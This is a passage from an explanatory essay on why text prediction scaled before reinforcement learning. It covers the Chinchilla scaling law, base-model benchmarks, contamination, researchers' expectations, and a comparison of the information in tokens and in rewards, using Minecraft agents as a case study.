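GPT-3's loss was close to what researchers had expected from smaller models. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind studied this relationship in 2022 by training more than 400 language models, and used the results to design a model called Chinchilla. They described the loss with this formula:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

- L is the average log loss per token on new text.
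- N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens.
- E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited network and unlimited data. It includes the entropy of the text, the part nobody could predict.
- A/N^α is the extra loss from having a finite network. The exponent α sets how fast it shrinks as the network grows.
- B/D^β is the extra loss from having finite data, and β plays the same part for data.

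Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, found that the published constants were wrong. They recovered 240 of the original data points from the colours in a chart and fitted the formula again. The original fitting program had stopped too early, and rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 had made the fit worse still. The corrected formula is:

L(N, D) = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

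Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters (N) and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens (D), or 20 per parameter. N^0.3478 is about 5,915 and D^0.3658 is about 27,740. The two extra losses are therefore 482.01/5,915 = 0.081 and 2085.43/27,740 = 0.075, which bring the total loss to 1.974. The last column below converts each loss back into a probability, the geometric mean of the probabilities the model assigns to the correct tokens.

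| Parameters | Tokens | Loss from finite network | Loss from finite data | Total loss | Average probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 0.357 | 0.356 | 2.530 | 8.0% |
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.974 | 13.9% |
| 700 billion | 14 trillion | 0.037 | 0.032 | 1.886 | 15.2% |

Training computation is roughly proportional to N × D, so the third model needs a hundred times as much as the second, and this raises the average probability by just over one percentage point. The larger two rows are extrapolations, because the original models had up to about 16 billion parameters and were trained on up to about 500 billion tokens.

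The formula helps developers divide computation between model size and training data. With the corrected constants, the best ratio is around 20 tokens per parameter, whereas the original constants implied about 70. GPT-3 was trained on fewer than two. The formula predicts a loss of 2.009 for a model with GPT-3's size and amount of data, and 1.992 for one with 51 billion parameters and a trillion tokens, using the same computation. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) confirms that this advice holds up when the details of the analysis vary. The formula's exact form is less certain. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a different one that, on one large set of training runs, reduced the error in extrapolating to larger models by about two-thirds.

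### What the law leaves out

The scaling law predicts a model's average loss over all tokens, but it doesn't predict which skills the model will have at that loss. Suppose one token in 10,000 is the answer to an addition problem, and the probability a model assigns to those answers rises from 0.1 to 0.9. The model has gone from nearly useless at addition to fairly reliable, but its average loss has fallen by only 0.00022, which is too little to notice in the table above.

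Smooth progress on each token can also look sudden in a test. If a model must get all ten tokens of an answer right, a probability of 0.8 per token gives a correct answer about 11 per cent of the time. Raising the probability to 0.95 per token increases this to about 60 per cent.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) reports that the company accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with far less computation. From models trained with at least 1,000 times less computation, it also predicted GPT-4's success rate on most of the problems in HumanEval, a programming test. But the HumanEval prediction worked only for problems that the smaller models already solved occasionally, and OpenAI left out the 15 hardest. On another task, scores had fallen as models grew, and GPT-4 reversed the trend. Gwern wrote of GPT-3 that he knew of nobody who had predicted quantitatively when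 its abilities would appear, or who could say what the next reduction in loss would bring.

### Gwern's argument about the last reductions in loss

Gwern nevertheless gave a reason to expect that small reductions in loss would bring important abilities. He measured loss in bits per character, where one bit is the loss from guessing between two equally likely options. A network that has learned nothing about text has a loss of 8 bits. Learning letter frequencies lowers this to about 5, and learning common words and punctuation lowers it to 3 or 4. At around 2 bits, the network's sentences begin to make sense.

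Later improvements are tiny on average but concern things readers care about. Gwern's example is "Janelle ate some ice cream, because she likes sweet things like ice cream". A network that guesses at random between "he" and "she" loses one bit on this 73-character sentence, or 0.014 bits per character. One that lets a dead character speak ten sentences later loses less than a ten-thousandth of a bit per character. By Gwern's estimate, people need about 0.7 bits per character, and models at the time still needed over 0.4 bits more. He argued that "the last bits are deepest" because models learn easy patterns first, and that this gap must contain everything they still got wrong, including causal reasoning, other people's motives and the direction of an argument.

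Gwern had doubts about the argument. It reminded him of AIXI, which is intelligent in theory but impossible to run. Learning to reason by predicting text might take more text than exists, or a network might keep memorising facts and never learn to reason. He took GPT-3 as evidence that the approach worked in practice. Brown and colleagues also found that lower loss came with better results across a broad range of tasks, so the improvement wasn't confined to quirks of the training text.

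Gwern's point that harder abilities tend to bring smaller reductions in average loss is convincing, but his claim that a model with human-level loss must understand what people understand is much weaker. A network can also lower its loss by learning rare names, dates and quotations, and the argument doesn't show that it will run out of these before it has to reason. Human-level loss is also a poor marker of understanding, because people can understand a text without being able to guess its exact words. The small model that beat every participant in Shlegeris and colleagues' prediction experiment was plainly worse than the participants at reasoning.

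### Base models on exams

The *GPT-4 Technical Report* compares exam scores before and after RLHF, which helps separate the contributions of prediction and RL. The report's best-known result, a score around the top 10 per cent on a simulated bar exam, came from the model after RLHF. But OpenAI also gave the multiple-choice parts of its exams to the base model, which averaged 73.7 per cent, compared with 74.0 per cent after RLHF. OpenAI concluded that the model's ability on exams came mainly from pretraining.

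RLHF raised some exam scores and lowered others. The score in AP Chemistry, an American school exam, rose from 58.3 to 71.7 per cent, while the score in AP Microeconomics fell from 90.0 to 76.7 per cent. Many of these exams are short, and the drop in microeconomics was four questions out of 30. The average across exams is more reliable, but it covers only multiple-choice questions, which the models answered after seeing worked examples. OpenAI didn't make the same comparison for written answers, because its method of collecting them probably favoured a model that could follow instructions. The result also doesn't show what RLVR can add.

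The GPT-4 base model also scored 86.4 per cent on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, and 67.0 per cent on HumanEval. OpenAI's earlier GPT-3.5 scored 70.0 and 48.1 per cent. The best models from other developers that were not trained specifically for these tests had scored 70.7 and 26.2 per cent.

Small open base models now score about as well as GPT-4's base model on some tests. *No Second Run* (2026) compares seven of them, including its own 801-30B-A3B, whose name indicates 30 billion parameters with about 3 billion active per token. That model scored 92.8 per cent on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and 78.8 per cent on HumanEval, compared with 92.0 and 67.0 per cent for GPT-4's base model. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) gives Mellum 2, which activates 2.5 billion parameters per token, 81.7 per cent on GSM8K and 59.3 per cent on MMLU-Pro, a harder version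 of MMLU. Comparisons between reports are rough because prompts and scoring methods vary, so *Motif 3* (2026) does not compare its base model with others.

Small base models do poorly on competition mathematics. *Think Twice* (2026) tested a range of them with identical prompts. The best scored 86.2 per cent on GSM8K, but none got more than 3.3 per cent, or one problem out of 30, on the 2026 AIME, a contest for strong American school students.

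Recent base models are also a less pure test of learning by imitating people than GPT-3 was. Developers now often include problems and solutions written by other language models in pretraining data, and some of those models were trained with RL. Part of a 2026 base model's skill may therefore come from another model's RL training. GPT-4's pretraining data already included some of the practice problems published with GSM8K, and OpenAI advised readers to take this into account when interpreting its score on that test.

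### Whether the models had seen the answers

Good scores may also reflect memory, because exams and benchmarks are on the web, and if a model trains on the web, its training data may include the questions. Brown and colleagues tried to remove test material from GPT-3's training data, but a bug left some of it in and retraining would have cost too much. *ChatGPT Participates in a Computer Science Exam* (2023) notes that other researchers had found evidence that GPT-4 was tested on its training data, and that outsiders couldn't check the exam results because OpenAI hadn't released the questions.

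OpenAI's own checks found substantial overlap between test questions and GPT-4's pretraining data, but little effect on most scores. The company searched the data for three random 50-character strings from each question. It found matches for 39 per cent of the questions on the LSAT, the American law school entrance test, but GPT-4's estimated score rose from 163 to 169 when these were removed. A quarter of the HumanEval problems were in the data, and removing them lowered the score from 67.0 to 65.6 per cent. The largest fall was in the multiple-choice part of AP English Literature, from 72.7 to 60.0 per cent, but only about ten questions remained after OpenAI removed the matches.

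These checks miss reworded or translated questions. They also can't separate memory from skill when the training data contains hundreds of similar problems. Models that relied on familiar material would show a gap like the one in *Think Twice* between GSM8K and the new AIME, but the AIME is also far harder, which could explain the gap by itself.

New tests are more informative. *ChatGPT Participates in a Computer Science Exam* reports that ChatGPT with GPT-4 scored 24 of 40 points on the researchers' own university algorithms exam, about the same as the average student. That model had been trained with RLHF, so the result is better evidence about memorisation than about what prediction alone can do.

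The cleanest test of base models is how well they predict new text. A good predictor can compress text by giving likely tokens short codes, and the compressed size depends directly on log loss. *Uncheatable Eval* (2026) compares 80 models this way on regularly updated text. In its July 2026 results, Alibaba's Qwen3 base model with 8 billion parameters compressed the text to an average of 6.80 per cent of its original size, and the 14-billion-parameter version compressed it to 6.53 per cent. Memorising old benchmarks wouldn't help, so the larger model had learned something about text in general.

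Those percentages correspond to about 0.54 and 0.52 bits per byte. A byte is roughly a character in English prose, so both models are below the 0.7 bits that Gwern gave for people. The comparison is loose, because the test covers several kinds of text and the harder ones take nearly 0.8 bits. But matching people at prediction has been easier than matching their understanding, since base models of this size still make reasoning mistakes that a careful reader wouldn't.

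## Who was surprised, and by what

Many researchers now say they didn't expect text prediction to work so well. But people who know how something turned out tend to misremember what they expected, so what researchers wrote before GPT-3, and forecasts they made before a result came in, are better evidence than later interviews.

### What researchers wrote beforehand

When Demis Hassabis co-founded DeepMind in 2010, his business plan called the idea that language is intelligence expressed "mistaken yet highly influential," according to Sebastian Mallaby's book *The Infinity Machine* (2026). Hassabis thought language was a system of symbols that couldn't teach a machine about the world by itself. The machine would have to act, either as a robot or in a game-like simulation.

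Some researchers at OpenAI took a similar view. Gauthier and Mordatch (2016), in *A Paradigm for Situated and Goal-Driven Language Learning*, proposed training agents to use language to cooperate with people, and defined understanding by how useful the language was. OpenAI's *Learning to communicate* (2017) hypothesized that agents would come to truly understand language by learning what words do in the world, not by "spotting patterns in a huge corpus of text". To begin with, OpenAI put agents in simple simulated worlds and gave them goals that they could best achieve by communicating, so that they would invent their own language. The accompanying paper, *Emergence of grounded compositional language in multi-agent populations* (2017), acknowledges in its abstract that statistical patterns in text had already improved translation and question answering, but calls them insufficient for intelligent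 interaction with people.

Three years later, OpenAI's GPT-3 learned a wide range of language tasks from such a corpus. But not everyone at OpenAI held the 2017 hypothesis, even at the time. In 2017, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever trained the network at OpenAI that learned to track sentiment by predicting product reviews.

Other researchers seem not to have considered the question. In "Simulators" (2022), the pseudonymous researcher janus wrote that "surprisingly little conceptual attention" had gone to the limit of self-supervised learning, meaning what a system would be like if it met its training objective almost perfectly. Theorists had studied this limit for RL, with AIXI as the best-known example, but janus knew of no explicit discussion of it for text prediction before the GPT models. The 2016 Google paper *Exploring the Limits of Language Modeling* gave better speech recognition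 and translation as reasons to improve language models, and didn't mention general intelligence.

Andrej Karpathy, who later judged OpenAI's early work on web-using agents premature, wrote a popular tutorial in 2015 on networks that predict text one character at a time. When janus asked whether he had considered then what would happen if language modelling really worked, Karpathy said no, and seemed as puzzled as janus about why he hadn't.

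In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Gwern quotes a 2011 paper by Ronan Collobert and colleagues, who noted that people predicted English text better than simple statistical models by about 0.2 bits per character. They asked whether a system could learn grammar and "the nature of the world" by closing that gap. The idea was available at least nine years before GPT-3, but few people pursued it.

### The researchers who expected more

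Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, made the clearest prediction in an interview for *The Next Word* (Seabrook, 2019), a *New Yorker* article published seven months before GPT-3. He said that a system that predicted the next word well enough "ought to understand" (quoted in Mind Matters' *Can a Machine Really Write for the New Yorker?*, 2020). He was more cautious about whether this would happen, saying only that researchers couldn't rule it out once networks were as large as the brain. The Gradient's *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence* quotes another remark from the interview, about GPT-2: "Give it the compute, give it the data, and it will do amazing things".

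The evidence for Alec Radford and Dario Amodei comes from papers they wrote with others. These include the 2019 GPT-2 paper, which reported that language models begin to learn tasks "without any explicit supervision", and *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, which OpenAI published in January 2020. *Scaling Laws* forecast how loss would fall as models grew, and GPT-3's loss followed the forecast closely. The paper did not forecast what GPT-3 would be able to do.

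Someone could also believe strongly in larger networks and still expect them to learn from reward rather than text. OpenAI's Greg Brockman said of the Dota system, which learned by RL, that the team "kept waiting to hit a wall" and never did. Gwern described OpenAI's strategy in 2020 as running simple RL algorithms on large, simple networks. His short list of people who had expected deep learning to go so far includes Sutskever and Amodei, but also Shane Legg, who had defined intelligence in terms of reward.

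### What researchers have said since

Within months of GPT-3's release, Gwern wrote that it had surprised him. He had expected the benefits of scale to be shrinking once models reached 100 billion parameters, as seemed to have happened with several other large language models. GPT-3 was larger than that and showed no such slowdown. He also admitted that he had been highly sceptical when he first heard similar ideas in 2004, and said of their supporters, "I was wrong and they were right".

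In September 2025, Patel asked Richard Sutton what had surprised him most in his career. Sutton named the effectiveness of neural networks on language: "That was a surprise, it wasn't expected. Language seemed different." He also called the result gratifying, as a victory for simple, general methods over systems with hand-built knowledge. AlphaGo and AlphaZero had surprised and gratified him in the same way. He was therefore conceding that networks could handle language, but he said in the same interview that imitation was the wrong starting point for intelligence.

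Hassabis called large models "almost unreasonably effective for what they are" in Patel's interview *Demis Hassabis*. He said their success had surprised almost everyone, including the people who first worked on scaling. Five or more years earlier, he said, he would have thought a network might need another algorithmic breakthrough to form abstract concepts. In an interview at Stanford, published by McDowell (June 2026), he said the effectiveness of transformers on language was "probably the only surprise to me" on the scientific side in 15 years.

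*The Infinity Machine* gives one reason for Hassabis's mistake, based on his conversations with Mallaby after ChatGPT's release. Hassabis had thought human behaviour was far too varied for any dataset to capture. He might have guessed that describing it would take 10^50 bits, but roughly 14 trillion words from the internet (about 10^13) seemed to be enough. He concluded that human experience is less varied than he had thought, and said this was why he called language models "unreasonably effective".

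A model can learn from a small sample of a very large set if the set has regular structure. A vocabulary of only 1,000 words allows 10^30 strings of ten words. Most are nonsense, but the sensible ones still far outnumber the sentences on the web. A model can write new ones because it has learned how words combine. The success of imitation learning therefore doesn't show that people vary little, and may be better evidence that networks generalise well.

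The evidence that GPT-3 surprised Eliezer Yudkowsky is weaker. In "Simulators", janus quotes a forum question that calls GPT-3 "already an AI that Eliezer finds alarming", but Yudkowsky may have been alarmed without being surprised. The person asking also pointed out that discussions of AI safety were mostly about an AI's goals, whereas GPT-3 was a model for predicting text. According to janus, the theory that Yudkowsky and others had developed started from a system whose behaviour follows from a goal. This suggests that Yudkowsky hadn't expected such a general system to come from text prediction.

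### A forecasting contest

Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, arranged a more direct test of expectations. He helped create MATH, a set of 12,500 competition mathematics problems. *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) introduced the set and argued that scaling was solving most other text-based tasks but would be impractical for achieving strong mathematical reasoning if trends continued, and that new algorithms would probably be necessary.

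In August 2021, when the best score on MATH was 6.9 per cent, Steinhardt paid forecasters to predict the best scores on four tests at the end of June in each of the next four years. These were the results for June 2022:

| Test | Forecast | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 (recognising actions in videos) | 73.0% | 75.3% |
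| CIFAR-10 (classifying images altered to fool the network) | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The forecasters also gave ranges they thought had a 90 per cent chance of containing the result. Both text results were above those ranges, while both vision results were inside them. The forecasters had underestimated language models, but not AI in general, since progress on altered images was slower than they expected. Steinhardt (2022), in *Has Progress on Math been Surprising?*, described progress on MATH as much faster than predicted, and he had thought the forecast of 52 per cent for 2025 was too high.

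The 50.3 per cent score came from Minerva, which Google announced on the day the forecasts closed. If Google had announced it a day later, the 2022 forecast would have looked much better, but Minerva would still have nearly reached the 2025 forecast three years early.

The forecasters' predictions were still too low in later years. They had predicted 21 per cent for June 2023, but the actual score was 69.6 per cent, according to *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023). They had predicted 31 per cent for June 2024. A separate question, *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* (Barnett, 2021), closed at the start of 2025 with a best score of 94.8 per cent.

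The rise from 7 to 50 per cent is the best evidence for imitation. Google made Minerva by training a language model further on about 26 billion tokens of mathematical text. Hendrycks and colleagues were right that a larger model alone wouldn't be enough, but the extra step was mostly more training to predict human writing. The 2023 record came from a version of GPT-4 that was also trained on its own solutions, filtered to keep those with right answers, which amounts to a simple form of RL. By late 2024 the best scores came from o1, which OpenAI trained with extensive RL.

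People who took the early results seriously were less surprised later. Steinhardt published his own forecasts in July 2022, and the MATH score a year later was slightly below his median. In another tournament that year, forecasters with strong records on general questions initially gave a 5 per cent chance of a score above 55 per cent in 2024. Steinhardt explains that they hadn't anticipated Minerva. AI experts in the tournament did better, with a median forecast of 80 per cent for 2024.

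The contests show that the surprise was real and extended well beyond RL researchers, but not how RL researchers in particular would have done. From informal conversations, Steinhardt first suspected that most machine-learning researchers would do worse than the paid forecasters. After the experts did well in the tournament, he thought people probably forecast more carefully when they have to write down a number.

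### Four different surprises

Several things about language models were surprising, and each affects a different part of the RL-first view.

One surprise was that a network without a body or senses could learn so much about the world. This contradicts the claim that language has to be grounded, or connected to experience, before a system can use it well. In the Stanford interview that McDowell published, Hassabis said that language may contain more grounding than linguists thought, and that human testers add some when they approve or reject a model's answers. The testers can't be the main explanation, because GPT-3 and the GPT-4 base model had broad abilities before any such feedback. But the surprise doesn't extend to physical skill. Hassabis told Mallaby he thinks a person can't fully understand weight without having picked something up, and he told Patel that robots will still need to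 learn how to act in the world.

Language models also became general before they became good at pursuing goals. Silver and colleagues had expected perception, language and planning to develop together because an agent needed them to earn reward. GPT-3 could write about almost any subject but had no stable goal of its own. The philosopher David Chalmers, whom janus quotes, compared it to a chameleon that can take the shape of many agents. In "Simulators", janus calls the network a simulator and the characters it writes simulacra. The network can write both sides of an argument without favouring either, unlike a Go program's policy, which is itself the player.

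One reader of "Simulators" objected that models solve many problems without simulating the process that produced the text. An author may scramble a password with a formula and publish the scrambled version before the password. Simulating the author's steps doesn't help a model predict the password, because the author already knew it and the model has to work backwards. This is a good objection to the idea that prediction works by simulation, but it doesn't affect the distinction between a network and its characters. That distinction shows that breadth can come without a single goal, but it doesn't settle whether an agent needs reward to pursue a goal well. Sutton rejects even the claim about breadth, because he defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals and doesn't think that predicting tokens is a goal.

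In-context learning was probably the least expected ability. Researchers had forecast only the model's loss, and Gwern considered in-context learning "even more surprising" than GPT-3's gains in knowledge. It contradicts the claim that an imitator can learn only the skills in its examples. But it doesn't show that imitation produces this flexibility better than RL does, since DeepMind's agents had also learned how to learn, which surprised their designers too. It also doesn't meet Sutton's demand for a system that keeps learning from what happens to it, because the weights don't change.

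The most direct challenge to the RL-first view is that pretraining produced broad abilities without reward, so reward isn't necessary for them. Silver and colleagues' "Reward Is Enough" makes a different claim, that reward is sufficient, which the success of another method can't refute. GPT-3 also doesn't refute the paper's argument that human data can't prepare a system for goals and environments unlike any human ones, because GPT-3's tasks all came from the human world.

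### How OpenAI and DeepMind changed course

In October 2020, Gwern saw DeepMind and OpenAI as making opposite bets. In his account, DeepMind expected to reproduce abilities of a mammal's brain, such as memory, exploration and planning, one at a time, and to enlarge each part once it had found the right algorithm. OpenAI was betting that simple methods would become intelligent with enough computation. It had less money than DeepMind, which Google funded, so it created a for-profit subsidiary to attract investors. Gwern thought OpenAI had little to lose, because it could never have beaten DeepMind using DeepMind's methods.

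OpenAI moved from games to text over about two years. It retired Universe in 2018, the year of GPT-1, and its Dota system played its last public matches in 2019, the year of GPT-2. OpenAI had trained the Dota system with an RL algorithm called proximal policy optimisation. It later used the same algorithm to train InstructGPT on human preferences, with RL now serving to improve a model that had already learned a great deal.

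Gwern noted that 152 days after GPT-3's announcement, no other laboratory had trained a comparable model with more than 17 billion parameters. Five months is a short time to plan and train such a model, so this is only weak evidence that they doubted the approach. Gwern also thought it unlikely that many organisations would change their research philosophy or that GPT-3 would start an arms race, but both happened.

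By 2022 DeepMind was training large language models, including Chinchilla. Hassabis later told Patel that about half of DeepMind's effort went into scaling and half into inventing new methods. Some of his colleagues still worked on systems that learn everything from scratch, and he saw no theoretical reason why this couldn't work. But he said it "doesn't make sense not to make use of" existing knowledge. He thought the quickest route to general intelligence was to start with what people had already written and add planning and search like AlphaZero's.

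Hassabis had wanted to develop general AI more slowly, in something like an international research centre, while specialised systems such as DeepMind's protein-folding program AlphaFold delivered benefits. In the interview that McDowell published, he said chatbots changed this plan by turning language models into a commercial product that companies could improve with engineering and money. DeepMind now operates in what he calls probably the most ferocious competitive environment there has ever been.

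## How much a model learns from a token and from a reward

OpenAI and DeepMind had come to train models on prediction first and reward second, as Yann LeCun recommended in 2016. LeCun compared learning to a cake, with prediction as the bulk of it and RL as the cherry on top. He ranked these kinds of training by how much information a network gets from each example. His reasoning is now the leading explanation for why imitation of text scaled up before learning from reward did.

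### The numbers behind the cake

LeCun showed the cake at the NIPS conference in Barcelona, and *Highlights of NIPS 2016*, an attendee's report, already calls it "infamous". In slides from the following month, LeCun (2017) roughly estimated how many bits of information each layer provides. In pure RL, the machine predicts an occasional reward, which provides a few bits for some examples. In supervised learning, it predicts a category or a few numbers, which provide 10 to 10,000 bits per example. In predictive learning, it predicts any part of its input from any other part, which provides millions of bits. LeCun added that this was "not a jab at RL", which his laboratory at Facebook also worked on.

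Synced (2019) quotes the principle behind the figures: the number of examples a large network needs depends on how much information it has to predict, and "the more you ask of the machine, the larger it can be". A few thousand rewards can't determine billions of weights, so a network that learns only from reward gains little from being large.

LeCun's example of prediction was future frames of video, which contain much more information than text. At 17 bits per token, a thousand-token web page contains at most 17,000 bits, which is closer to his figure for supervised learning. But LeCun also called the millions of bits in video unreliable. Much of that information describes details that hardly matter, such as the movement of leaves, whereas a person chose almost every word on a web page.

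### The information in one token

Information measures surprise. If a model gives an event probability q and the event happens, the model receives −log₂ q bits, which is its log loss in bits. With a vocabulary of 131,072 (2^17) tokens, an untrained model that assigns them equal probability receives 17 bits from each token, the maximum entropy for a vocabulary of that size.

A model learns less from each token as training progresses. In the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord starts from about 16 bits per token, based on the vocabularies of GPT-3 and GPT-4. This falls to about 11 bits once a model knows how common each token is, and he estimates about 3 bits for most of pretraining.

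The corrected Chinchilla formula gives a similar result of 2.85 bits per token (a loss of 1.974 nats). But 2.62 of those bits are the constant E, which training cannot remove and which is mostly noise, such as the name a novelist happened to give a character. A model as good as Chinchilla therefore has only about 0.23 bits per token left to gain.

### The information in one reward

A pass-or-fail reward has only two values. If the model succeeds with probability p, a success gives it −log₂ p bits and a failure gives it −log₂(1 − p). Weighting each by how often it happens gives the average:

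information per attempt = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

| Chance of success | Bits from a success | Bits from a failure | Average bits per attempt | Attempts needed per bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 3.32 | 0.152 | 0.469 | 2 |
| 0.01 | 6.64 | 0.0145 | 0.081 | 12 |
| 0.001 | 9.97 | 0.0014 | 0.011 | 88 |
| 1 in 131,072 | 17 | 0.00001 | 0.00014 | 7,100 |

A rare success is very informative, but a learner that almost never succeeds gets little information from most attempts, because failure is so predictable. Its training is also erratic, because most batches contain no success and an occasional batch contains one that dominates the update. The formula is symmetrical, so a model that succeeds 99.9 per cent of the time also receives only 0.011 bits per attempt.

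The last row describes an untrained model guessing a single token. A single demonstration would give it 17 bits. By trial and error, it would need about 390,000 guesses to have a 95 per cent chance of finding the right token at least once. If the answer had ten tokens, each guess would have a 1 in 2^170 chance of being right. No feasible amount of computation would produce a success, so nobody could train a language model from random weights by rewarding only complete correct answers.

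Even when a model usually succeeds, a demonstration gives at least as much information on average as a reward. At p = 0.9, learning that the likely answer was right gives only 0.152 bits, while a reward gives 0.469 on average, but the first figure is for one outcome and the second is an average over all outcomes. In the earlier question about primes, the model gave "77" a probability of 0.20, "78" 0.60 and "58" 0.20. If these are treated as its beliefs about which answer is right, a demonstration gives 1.37 bits on average and a reward gives 0.87. With only two possible answers, the average amounts are equal.

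When a question has one right answer, a reward can't give a model more information about that answer than a demonstration does, because the demonstration contains the answer and the reward depends only on the answer and the model's guess. On an open-ended task, a reward can show that the model's own method works, which someone else's demonstration may not show.

How long a learner stays at low success rates matters too. If every tenfold improvement in success rate takes about the same computation, a model that starts at 1 success in 100,000 attempts uses four-fifths of its computation to reach a 10 per cent success rate. That assumption is doubtful, because scaling laws describe log loss, not success rates, and going from 90 to 99 per cent may also take a lot of computation. But on a hard task, the model is likely to spend a long time at success rates so low that rewards carry almost no information.

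Self-play avoids this problem by keeping the chance of winning near one half, where each result carries almost a full bit.

### A millionfold gap on long tasks

The table shows information per attempt, but the computation an attempt requires depends on how many tokens it uses. Ord notes that the first version of DeepSeek-R1 used about 12,000 tokens for each problem from the AIME mathematics contest, and that a version released in May 2025 used about 23,000. If the only reward is a pass or fail at the end, the model receives less than 0.0001 bits per token.

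Agent tasks take even longer. METR allowed OpenAI's o3 about 16 million tokens per task, counting both input and output, and o3 succeeded half the time on tasks that take people about an hour and a half. Ord guesses that such a task needs around a million output tokens, so the reward provides at most one bit per million tokens. Pretraining provides about 3 bits per token, so he concludes that RL on these tasks offers roughly a millionth as much information per unit of computation. Models have since taken on longer tasks, which widens the gap unless developers give rewards during the task.

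Ord notes that these figures are upper limits. A model may not use all the information it receives, and a score for partial success can carry more than one bit. The information also varies in value, since whether an attempt succeeded is nearly always relevant to the task, while the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board rarely matters. He accepts that the argument may therefore be much weaker than it first seems.

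The figure of 3 bits also includes noise that no model could learn to predict. If only 0.23 bits per token are learnable, as the Chinchilla formula suggests, the gap on a million-token task shrinks to about 230,000 bits. That gap is still very large and supports the claim that pretraining offers more to learn, but it doesn't measure how much more useful ability a model gains.

### Learning Minecraft from videos and rewards

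The game Minecraft is one place to test whether imitation can solve the problem of rare rewards. Each game takes place in a randomly generated world. To get a diamond, a player has to cut wood, make tools, mine stone and iron, smelt the iron in a furnace and dig deep underground. This takes experienced players about 20 minutes, or 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions.

In *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) trained an agent to play Minecraft with the same mouse and keyboard controls as a person, choosing an action 20 times a second. To get a single log, the agent has to hold the attack button for 60 consecutive steps. If it pressed the button at random half the time, the probability of 60 presses in a row would be (1/2)^60, or less than one in a billion billion.

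The researchers found about 270,000 hours of Minecraft videos online and kept about 70,000 hours of suitable footage. The videos didn't record which keys the players had pressed, so behaviour cloning had no actions to copy. The researchers paid people to play while software recorded their actions, and used 1,962 hours of this play to train a separate network to infer the actions from the video. This network received later frames as well as earlier ones, which made its task much easier than predicting the next action from earlier frames alone. It identified key presses with 90.6 per cent accuracy, and the researchers used it to label the 70,000 hours of online footage.

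They then trained a network with 500 million parameters to imitate the labelled play, which took about nine days on 720 graphics processors. The agent learned to cut down trees, swim and hunt, but it made only 0.19 crafting tables per hour, compared with 5.44 for the paid players. After further training to imitate people building simple houses, it made tables 213 times as often and began to make stone tools.

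For the comparison with RL, the researchers used a smaller network and set it the goal of making a diamond pickaxe within ten minutes. They gave it a reward for each item along the way and ran about 1.3 million games, with three different starting points:

| Starting point for RL | Final reward | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | Almost none | Occasional sticks, but no reliable way of getting logs |
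| Imitation of the online videos | About 13 | Iron ore and furnaces, but no smelted iron |
| Imitation of the online videos, then of beginners' first minutes in a new world | 25 | Diamonds in almost 20% of games, diamond pickaxes in 2.5% |

People given the same goal obtained diamonds in 15 per cent of games and diamond pickaxes in 12 per cent. The best agent found diamonds about as often as they did, whereas agents trained by imitation alone did so far less often. RL greatly improved performance, but only for an agent that could already earn some of the rewards.

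The agent in the second row got stuck at smelting, probably because it rarely tried to smelt iron even when it had the materials. The information in a reward depends on the chance of success at the next step, which for this agent was close to zero. More imitation of the early game gave RL a better starting point.

RL could also destroy what the agent had learned from imitation. Baker and colleagues penalised the agent for moving too far from the imitative policy. When they removed this penalty, it stopped improving after about 100,000 games and could make only early items such as planks and crafting tables. They think it lost later skills while it was learning the first ones, before the later skills had earned any reward.

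The experiment doesn't show that human examples are necessary. Baker and colleagues tried one RL algorithm from scratch, with controls that made success by chance almost impossible, and gave it less computation than imitation had received.

### Diamonds without human examples

An agent called DreamerV3 later obtained diamonds without any human data (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, *Nature*, 2025). It found diamonds in all ten training runs, each of which took 100 million steps of play and about nine days on a single graphics processor.

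DreamerV3 learns a world model, a network that predicts the observation and reward that follow each action. A second network chooses actions, and a third estimates their value. These two networks learn from sequences of about 15 steps that the world model generates, so the agent can train on far more steps than it takes in the real environment.

The researchers also made success much more likely. An agent could craft an item with one action instead of moving it around with a mouse, and blocks broke faster, so the agent didn't have to hold a button for hundreds of steps. It earned a reward of 1 for each of 12 milestones from the first log to the diamond. With these changes, ordinary RL got further than it had in OpenAI's experiment. The preprint *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) reports average scores of 5.1, 6.3 and 7.1 for three established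 algorithms and 9.1 for DreamerV3. None of the three found a diamond, but some made iron pickaxes. So OpenAI's agent failed to learn from scratch partly because of the controls.

DreamerV3 was also unreliable. At the end of training it obtained a diamond in only 0.4 per cent of games, although each lasted up to 30 minutes. OpenAI's agent, trained by imitation and then RL, obtained one in almost 20 per cent of ten-minute games, with harder controls. But OpenAI used far more computation, so the difference doesn't show how much the human data helped.

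DreamerV3 gets most of its information from prediction. At every step the world model has to reconstruct an image of 12,288 numbers, while a game of up to 36,000 steps has only 12 milestone rewards. On 14 tasks, Hafner and colleagues stopped either the images or the rewards from shaping what the network learned about its surroundings, and found that performance depended mainly on the images. Larger versions of DreamerV3 also scored higher and needed less play, as one would expect from LeCun's principle when a network has a lot to predict.

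This is good evidence that models learn mostly from prediction, but it also shows that the data they predict doesn't have to come from humans. Pretraining on text gives the network something to predict at every step, as well as examples of behaviour that already works. DreamerV3 had only the first of these advantages, since it learned to predict the results of its own play.

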